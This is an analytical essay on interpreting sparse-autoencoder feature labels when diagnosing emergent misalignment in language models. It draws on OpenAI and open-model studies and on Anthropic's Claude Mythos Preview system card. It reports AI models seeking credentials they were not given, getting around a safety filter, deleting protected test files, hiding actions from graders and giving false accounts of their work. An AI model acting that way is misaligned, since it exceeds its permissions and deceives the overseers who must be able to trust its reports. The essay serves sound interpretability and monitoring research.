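Dupre la Tour and Mossing then compared 35 pairs of answers from one misaligned model, each with a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. The activations on the prompt are the same for both answers, so only the slopes differ. Subtracting one score from the other shows how far a feature favoured the bad answer over the good one, and largely removes features that only reflect the subject of the prompt.

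The researchers steered models with the top 100 features from each ranking. The attribution list contained more features that could raise or lower misalignment, and its features had a larger effect on average. The same was true in a second case, where a model sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

The estimate can be badly wrong if a feature's effect levels off between its current and average activation, so steering is still a useful check. But steering shows what a feature can do when researchers push it hard. Someone diagnosing a failure needs to know what the feature did on particular prompts, which attribution estimates.

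### Three readings of the "provocative" feature

The same feature came first by attribution in both cases. It was also the strongest of all the features tested for steering a model towards either failure, with a 53% increase in misalignment and a 40% increase in undesirable agreement. The evidence about its meaning points in different directions:

| Evidence | Reading |
|---|---|
| Web texts that activate it most, as summarised by GPT-5 | Long political arguments and emotionally charged public commentary |
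| Output words it promotes | "outrage", "screaming", "demands", "revolt", "evil" |
| Answers when steered upwards, as summarised by GPT-5 | Provocative, aggressive and incendiary, often with violent or extreme rhetoric |

An investigator whose dashboard showed only the first reading would probably have thought this feature was about politics. The misaligned model in the first case had learned to give inaccurate health information, so a politics feature would have looked irrelevant, and the investigator might well have discarded the most effective feature on the list. This mistake would resemble P2's wrong rejection in the DECODE study, but it would be harder to correct because rereading the examples would only confirm that they were political. An investigator who kept the feature might have blamed political text in the training data for the misalignment.

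The words "emotionally charged" in GPT-5's summary do suggest tone. A labelling prompt with a limit of two to six words, like the one in *SAE Interprets MoE*, would probably reduce the summary to something like "political argumentation". That label could still score well in a detection test, which doesn't measure the feature's effect on the output.

Showing the promoted words beside the examples, as Neuronpedia does, would help, though perhaps less than hoped. "Outrage", "demands" and "revolt" are all common in political writing, so a reader who had already decided the feature was about politics could take them as confirmation and dismiss "evil" as an oddity. Someone who saw the words first might think of anger or extremity instead.

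Dupre la Tour and Mossing named the feature "provocative" after its effect on the output. The name fits malice better than excessive agreement with a user, which is hardly provocative. They also associate the feature with "over-the-top content", which could cover exaggerated forms of both.

### Why inputs and outputs can differ

A feature that activates on one kind of text doesn't necessarily make the model produce that kind of text. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often features do both in Gemma 2 models. A feature's input score is the share of its top-activating tokens that are also among the 20 words it promotes. Its output score measures how much amplifying the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," raises the probability of those words.

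Features seldom had both high input scores and high output scores. Those in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and almost no effect on the promoted words, while those in the last third showed the reverse. One early feature fired on the word "primary", but amplifying it only made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing the phrase "primary school". A late feature promoted "hair" although none of its top-activating tokens was a word for hair. Removing features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective.

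Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures, and OpenAI's SAE covers a middle layer. The scores are based only on comparing individual words, so they can miss an effect on tone. Still, the low scores are a good reason not to infer a middle-layer feature's effect from its top examples.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined features that became less active after bad-advice training and tested which ones made misaligned models behave well again. Seven of the ten strongest had labels about answers, explanations or advice, which fits the title. The other three had labels about sad news, quotations in official announcements, and formal documents. Someone choosing features by label would have had little reason to test the one about sad news.

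The readings agreed much better for the strongest of these features, which OpenAI named "assistant persona". The web texts that activated it most were instructional, and in chats it fired most strongly on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Steering towards it produced clear, practical advice and brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested.

### Choosing features by label in open models

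In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) partially replicated the OpenAI work on openly available models, but used labels much earlier in the process. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on bad medical advice and, for each model, found the 200 features whose directions best matched the change in its activations. They then used labels and relevance ratings from Claude, along with a quick steering test on multiple-choice questions, to choose ten that seemed relevant to misalignment.

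The results resembled OpenAI's. One Llama feature fired on jailbreaks that asked the model to be evil, and steering with it produced plans for mass destruction. Removing the ten features from one layer significantly reduced misaligned answers, though not to zero. A later check with three training runs per model found all ten Llama features among the top 200 each time, so their appearance did not depend on a single run.

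But many of the features also became more active after training on good medical advice, to the authors' surprise. The increase was usually larger after bad advice, but an investigator who saw only the model trained on bad advice could have blamed that advice for a change that ordinary training also causes.

Readers who check these labels also see different evidence than the labeller did. Claude labelled each feature from eight chat examples and eight web examples, but the linked Neuronpedia dashboards show only examples from the web-style dataset. A unit can appear to have different meanings in different datasets, as neuron 221 did. One label mentions "AntiGPT" jailbreaks, which tell a model to do the opposite of what it normally would. A reader who found no such prompts on the dashboard might reject that part of the label even if it was correct.

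Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured how useful labels are for this kind of search. They started with the 200 features that rose most in each of four models. From these they chose about 30 candidates per model whose labels suggested harm, manipulation, sarcasm or jailbreaks, along with some safety-related features that had fallen. Only 25 of the 126 selected features (20%) produced misalignment when steered.

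Suspicious labels gave the researchers a useful shortlist that was far better than chance, although four out of five of the features on it did not produce misalignment when steered. For three of the models, the researchers also steered 50 features drawn at random from those whose activity had shifted most. The features chosen by label produced average misalignment rates of 2% to 5%, compared with 0.2% or less for the random ones. A feature's rank by change in activity did not predict its steering effect.

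This test can't measure how many effective features were missed because of their labels, and Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overlooked some whose labels didn't sound harmful. They would probably have overlooked OpenAI's "provocative" feature, because its label was about political argument.

They also found that the features best at causing misalignment were not always good at removing it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, lowering the strongest feature failed to restore good behaviour across all the types of bad advice, so a feature that can cause misalignment is not necessarily the one that caused it in a given case.

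### What the word "persona" adds

OpenAI tested these features before naming them, which is the best reply to the charge that researchers merely tell stories about labelled features. Steering worked in both directions and on several models, and different features produced different kinds of misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues also found a reason training would activate feature #10. Steering the original model with it made all the incorrect advice datasets easier to predict and almost all the correct ones harder. Training rewards better predictions, so training on bad advice would directly favour the feature.

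Feature #10 explains only part of the misbehaviour, although the label "persona" suggests a single character whose traits come as a set and whose activation would explain all of it. Steering with the feature made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts but left its score for factual errors at 0%, while models trained on bad advice scored between 61% and 92%. Other features, such as one for sarcasm and satire, did produce factual errors. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of any misaligned model, so the persona, if there is one, involves more than feature #10.

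OpenAI also compares steering to a "blunt instrument" that can leave answers incoherent or cut off, whereas training changes behaviour more subtly. A villainous voice under strong steering is therefore only limited evidence that the trained model was playing a villain.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who use human terms such as "deception" should define them by something observable and test simpler explanations. One such explanation is that almost any unusual training weakens a model's safety habits. When Gupta and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, about 6% of its coherent answers were misaligned. This is well below the rates seen after training on bad advice, but it suggests that some of the misbehaviour can occur without an evil character. The same explanation would also fit the rise that Arditi and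 Chen saw after training on good medical advice.

Better evidence for a persona comes from a method that uses no labels and defines "persona" in a way others can check. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5 14B read the same responses twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once with the speaker described as cautious. Because the responses were identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description.

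The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects, including code, and were present before any bad training. Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activations throughout training on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the model that had not been trained on bad advice made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

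These results support the idea that bad training draws on an existing representation of the kind of speaker talking. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which may be the only reason the wider misalignment didn't appear. The experiment also covered only one model, and finding directions for recklessness in Qwen doesn't show what feature #10 represents in GPT-4o.

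## Feature labels in Anthropic's investigation of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that early versions of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had sometimes misbehaved during training and when Anthropic staff used them. Some had searched for login credentials they hadn't been given, and a few had hidden what they had done. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, uses SAE features to help explain these incidents.

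OpenAI looked at what its features did to a model's answers before naming them. For much of its investigation, Anthropic instead started from a list of worrying concepts, found matching features, and looked for transcripts on which those features fired. The labels therefore influenced which incidents people read about as well as how they understood them. Outside researchers can't repeat the analysis because it requires access to the model's internal activity.

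### From a concept to a flagged transcript

The SAE covered one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic's monitoring of training had five steps:

1. Build pairs of contrasting texts for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), and use them to find matching features. Add other notable features that turned up while people were reading transcripts.
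2. Periodically sample transcripts from the later stages of training and record each feature's highest activation in each transcript.
3. Flag a transcript if that activation is in the 99th percentile compared with a reference set.
4. Have a Claude model sort the flagged transcripts into clusters, and discard those where the feature fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction.
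5. Filter the remaining clusters for worrying behaviour and have people read the worst.

The percentile measures how unusual an activation is, not whether the label is right. If the training transcripts resemble the reference set, every feature will flag about 1% of them, even if its label is wrong. With 50 features that fire independently, about 40% of transcripts ($1-0.99^{50}$) would get at least one flag. Long transcripts are also more likely to be flagged, since they contain more tokens on which a feature could activate strongly.

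The fourth step shows that even an accurate label doesn't establish what the model is doing. A "deception" feature that fires while the model reads a story about a liar matches its label, but the model isn't deceiving anyone.

The fifth step makes the published examples look more convincing than they are. Anthropic publishes only transcripts that combine a suspicious label with suspicious behaviour, so the two would match in every example even if the feature fired just as often in innocent transcripts. Anthropic doesn't report how many flagged transcripts turned out to be innocent, who wrote the labels, or how well the labels predict when the features fire, although its figures do show each feature's top-activating examples and the output words it promotes.

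### The files that the model could not delete

In one training episode, the model had to delete files as part of a code change. Because of a bug in the training set-up, it had no tool for deleting them, so it decided to empty them instead. While it was considering this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired. Anthropic says the result was a valid solution to the task.

Without the label, few people would have found this episode worrying, since a programmer who can't delete a file might well empty it and think no more about it. But Anthropic writes that the model was ignoring an implied restriction, that it "internally represents" doing so "as morally wrong", and that rewarding such behaviour could lead to other misbehaviour, as in emergent misalignment.

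That concern depends on reading the feature as a sign that the model had classed its own plan as wrong. Texts about guilt usually also contain a wrongful act, an apology or an accusation, so a feature for any of these could have similar top examples and get the same label. The feature might also respond to someone admitting that a solution isn't quite what was asked for, which careful engineers do routinely.

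hugobowne's *White-Box Interpretability*, a page of public notes on the card, describes the feature as activating on terms like "dishonest". If the model used that word in its own reasoning, the feature may simply have responded to the word, and the reasoning itself would be better evidence of how the model judged its plan. If the word comes from the feature's top examples, the feature may have as much to do with dishonesty as with guilt.

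Anthropic reports no steering test for this feature. A simple check would be to rerun the episode with an instruction that explicitly allows emptying the files. If the feature still fired as strongly, its activation would be weak evidence that the model thought it was breaking a rule. Researchers could also test whether the feature responds to guilt or to wrongdoing by using stories in which someone does wrong without remorse, and others in which someone feels guilty without having done wrong, such as the survivor of an accident.

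### Turning up "unsafe and risky code"

In Mythos Preview, strongly turning up features associated with forbidden actions often suppressed those actions. If a feature's label is right, a reader might expect turning the feature up to produce more of what the label names, as when turning up a Golden Gate Bridge feature made an earlier Claude model talk about the bridge (described in Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering*, 2024).

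The main example is a transcript in which a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it lacked the necessary credentials, and the user replied that the model had done this before. The model then began searching for credentials it was not supposed to have. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" fired periodically and peaked when the model suggested one of its most intrusive steps. The researchers generated many new continuations of this transcript with the feature turned up or down, and a language model judged whether the search continued.

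When the feature was turned up, the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to go on. According to hugobowne's *Section 4b*, whose values are read off the card's chart, the rate of continued searching fell from about 0.9 to nearly zero, while refusals rose to 1.0. These changes appeared at steering strengths well below those that made the output incoherent, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain them.

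Turning the feature down also reduced the search, but without refusals. The model tried to complete the task by ordinary means and never considered looking for the credentials. In some other settings, for which Anthropic shows no data, turning a feature up by a moderate amount increased the misbehaviour, and turning it up further led to refusals.

Anthropic's explanation is that these features have a "dual role", representing both the forbidden action and a negative judgement of it. A small increase makes the action more likely to come up, while a large one makes the judgement strong enough to cause a refusal. A simple formula shows how this could produce all of the results:

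$$P(\text{action}) = a(s)\,\big(1-r(s)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the feature, $a(s)$ is the chance that the model comes up with the action, and $r(s)$ is the chance that it then refuses. In an invented example, $a$ is 0.1 with the feature turned down and 0.5 without steering, and $r$ is 0 in both cases, so the model takes the action 10% and 50% of the time. With a moderate increase, $a$ is 0.9 and $r$ is 0.1, so it takes the action 81% of the time. With a large increase, $a$ and $r$ are both 1, so it never takes the action.

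The evidence for the negative judgement comes partly from emotion vectors, which are directions in the model's activations that researchers find by comparing stories about characters with different emotions. The ten emotion vectors closest to the "unsafe and risky code" feature were all for intense, unpleasant emotions. The top three were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each with a cosine similarity of 0.13. That is probably more than chance would produce in a space with thousands of dimensions, but no single emotion vector accounts for more than about 1.7% (0.13²) of the feature's squared length. The ten vectors also resemble one another, so they are not independent evidence. Anthropic suggests that the judgement engages a "guilt/refusal circuit", but does not report tracing one.

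Steering confirmed the label only for readers who took "unsafe and risky code" to mean recognising such code. They would have predicted the refusals, whereas readers who took it to mean writing such code would have predicted the wrong result. The top-activating examples can't show which reading is right, just as they couldn't show what OpenAI's "provocative" feature did to a model's answers.

An investigator who sees the feature active during an incident also can't tell from that alone whether it is encouraging the misbehaviour or holding it back. In the credential search, the feature was probably encouraging the misbehaviour, because turning it down made the search less likely. Anthropic describes the dual role as a recurring pattern, but its chart covers repeated runs from one transcript, so the chart can't show how common the pattern is.

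### Descriptions that are sentences

Anthropic compared the features with the output of an activation verbalizer, an earlier version of Mythos Preview trained to describe the activations at a single token. A feature has the same label wherever it fires, but the verbalizer writes a new description each time, often a whole phrase or sentence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Anthropic trains the two together and scores them on how closely the reconstructed activation matches the original, so the text has to carry information about the activation. But the score applies to the description as a whole, so a false detail can survive if it does little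 harm to the reconstruction.

Anthropic warns in the card that the verbalizer may confabulate, for example by inventing details of the context. But it counts a concept as solidly supported if the concept appears consistently in the verbalizer's descriptions, especially at several tokens. Consistency helps to rule out random errors but not systematic ones, because nearby tokens share most of their context and the same verbalizer describes them all.

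The card may contain an example of a confabulated detail. In one incident, the model accidentally saw the answer to an estimation task. The verbalizer's description gave the true value as 0.917, but hugobowne's notes on the card's figure give the leaked value as 0.859184. If the notes are right, the verbalizer correctly identified the subject but got the number wrong.

Comparing the feature labels with the verbalizer's descriptions was most useful when they suggested different things. In another incident, a safety filter blocked the model from writing something into a script. The model agreed that the block was appropriate but planned a way around it. Features labelled with secrecy, evasion and policy violation fired, although the text it was writing mentioned none of these. The verbalizer described the model as treating its plan as legitimate, and Anthropic concluded that the features showed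 it was circumventing a check, "but not that it thinks circumvention is wrong". Someone who saw only the labels might have concluded that the model was knowingly doing wrong.

In a third case, the model deleted a test file after being told not to modify any test files. The verbalizer's output mentioned a grader at about 10% of the tokens, but Anthropic found no active SAE feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suggested that the SAE was too small to have learned such a feature. That may well be right, but it makes the SAE a poor check on the verbalizer, because a missing feature could always explain why the two disagree. Anthropic also argued that the model saw the leaked answer by accident, since no worrying features were active when the model wrote the search that revealed it. The same problem weakens that argument.

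The features themselves may also have changed. Anthropic trained the SAE on one version of the model but analysed several, and found that a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during later training. Anthropic had more success explaining some misbehaviour by searching the training data for similar phrases and commands.

### What "aware" means in the card

Anthropic is often careful in its detailed accounts. It writes that neither method clearly showed that the model "knew its actions were explicitly wrong" during the credential search, and that the evidence showed only some awareness that they might be unsafe or cross boundaries. This caution matters because a feature for security risks would probably fire on a discussion of passwords whether or not anyone was misusing them.

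The card's opening summary goes further, stating that the model "often recognizes transgressive actions as such while taking them" and that the features active during cover-ups indicate that the model was "aware" of its deception. The evidence was better for the cover-ups than for the credential search. In the incident with the leaked answer, the model wrote in its reasoning that the range around its estimate should be "tight but not implausibly tight", which shows, regardless of the feature labels, that it was trying not to look suspicious.

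One of Anthropic's interpretations of that incident seems to rely too heavily on feature labels. When the model wrote that it had seen the answer unintentionally, features labelled "theft rationalization" and "just following orders" fired. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model regarded its explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse. But Anthropic had already concluded that the model had seen the answer by accident, and a feature that responds to excuses in general would fire whether the excuse was true or false. The excuse could still have been disingenuous as a justification for using the answer, but the labels can't establish that.

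*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) offers a broader alternative to the card's psychological language. The model may represent types of situations, such as having few options left or managing a known violation while someone is watching. Because people describe such situations in emotional words, a method that looks for emotions will find these representations. In earlier research that Peiris cites, strengthening a "desperation" vector made a model cheat more without making its writing sound desperate. This fits Peiris's explanation but doesn't rule out an emotion that has no effect on tone.

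Peiris notes that Anthropic reports SAE features but not emotion vectors for the cover-ups, and proposes measuring both. If the concealment features were strongly active while the emotion vectors stayed flat, monitoring the model's emotions would miss some of its most worrying behaviour. But the proposal relies on the label "concealment" being accurate, and Peiris does not apply the same doubts to SAE labels as to emotion names. Measuring both in the episode with the emptied files would be at least as useful, because it would show whether an emotion vector for guilt rises when the "guilt and shame" feature does.

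### How commentators retold the labels

Many commentators described the active features as knowledge, feelings or intentions. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* does so in its headline, and claims that the model apparently "knew exactly what it was doing" in the leaked-answer incident. The monkfrom.earth blog post *Claude Mythos Preview* draws a similar conclusion directly from the concealment features. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) draw the same kind of inference for policymakers in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

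| In the card | As retold | Retold by |
|---|---|---|
| A "guilt and shame" feature activated | The model took an action "it perceived as shameful" | Transformer |
| The same feature activated | The model ignored "felt moral wrongness" | hugobowne |
| Features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active | "It knew what it was doing" | monkfrom.earth |
| The same features were active | "A clear sign" that harmful acts and awareness of their impropriety can occur together | Verma and Tkeshelashvili |
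| The verbalizer produced a sentence about adding innocent-looking entries | The model's "own internal narration" | monkfrom.earth |

The account of the guilt feature changed the most in the retelling. *Transformer* wrote that the user had forgotten to supply the tool for deleting files, but the tool was missing because of a bug in a training exercise. This version turns the episode into a moral story about a forgetful user and a model that feels ashamed.

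These are examples of over-reading, but they can't show that the labels anchored anyone. Nobody showed the writers the same features without labels, and few of them are likely to have studied the features' activations. Some had good reason to write what they did. Zvi Mowshowitz's statement in *Claude Mythos* that the model "often knows it is transgressing" is close to the card's own summary. Headline writers also favour simple claims, and in the cover-ups the model's behaviour suggested knowledge even without the labels.

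According to the newsletter kenhuangus, the features "confirmed what the behavior implied". This suggests that they were independent evidence, but in the cover-up cases the researchers already knew what the model had done when they chose which features to show. They also had many features to choose from. One is numbered 2,527,250 in hugobowne's notes, which suggests that the SAE has more than 2.5 million. With that many, some labels could fit by chance, as with Llama's Bible neurons.

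Other writers kept more of the uncertainty. TechRadar's *Anthropic detects 'strategic manipulation' features in Claude Mythos* called the features "signals" and wrote that the model "appeared to be reasoning in strategic ways", though it also wrote that the model then hid those actions. Another newsletter, natural20, presented the labels as evidence that the model was deceptive but added that interpretability remains unsolved.

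### What the labels helped to find

A label can help people find incidents even if it is too unreliable to explain them. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain a real problem, and that a feature flags 1,000 transcripts, including 50 of those 100. Only 5% of the flagged transcripts contain a real problem, so the label alone would be a very poor diagnosis. But someone who reads the flagged transcripts will find problems 50 times as often as someone who reads transcripts at random. If people read each transcript before drawing conclusions, a bad label mainly wastes their time.

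Anthropic used its features in this way during training and sometimes fixed the problems they revealed. It never used the activations as a direct training signal. Doing so could have taught the model to suppress the monitored features without improving its behavior.

The methods also turned up things missing from the model's written reasoning. In one case, the model had instructions not to use macros, but it used them anyway and added an unused line to its code claiming that it hadn't. Its written reasoning didn't mention a grader, but the verbalizer described the line as a way to mislead one. Anyone who read the code could see the line, so the description mainly added a motive. Anthropic did not test whether thoughts about a grader had affected what the model did.

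For one claim, about test awareness, Anthropic measured how often its method gives a positive result in ordinary use. In staged safety tests, the verbalizer's output and the model's own words showed awareness of being tested in 7.6% of turns, and the model usually didn't mention it. In about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions, the verbalizer's output showed such awareness in only seven, or roughly 0.3%. Real sessions are less dramatic than the tests, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it shows that the verbalizer doesn't produce signs of test awareness in every setting. A similar figure for the concealment features, measured in honest sessions with comparable tasks, would make the cover-up analysis much stronger.

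### Later system cards

Anthropic kept the procedure in later system cards. In the card for Claude Opus 4.7, which refers back to the one for Mythos Preview, Anthropic again uses contrasting texts to find features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress.

Anthropic worded its later summary more confidently. In the Claude Mythos 5 card, it writes that when the model takes reckless and destructive actions, interpretability analyses indicate it "is aware that these actions are transgressive". The Mythos Preview summary included the qualifier "often", and that card's detailed section referred to "some degree of awareness".

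Anthropic also dropped a qualification when it later described Mythos Preview in its post introducing the verbalizer method. It wrote that the method "revealed Claude was internally thinking about how to avoid detection" when the model cheated on a training task. Anthropic discusses the method's limitations elsewhere in the post, and it released the code and a Neuronpedia tool for trying the method on several open models. Outside researchers can therefore measure how often the verbalizer confabulates on those models, but not on Mythos Preview.
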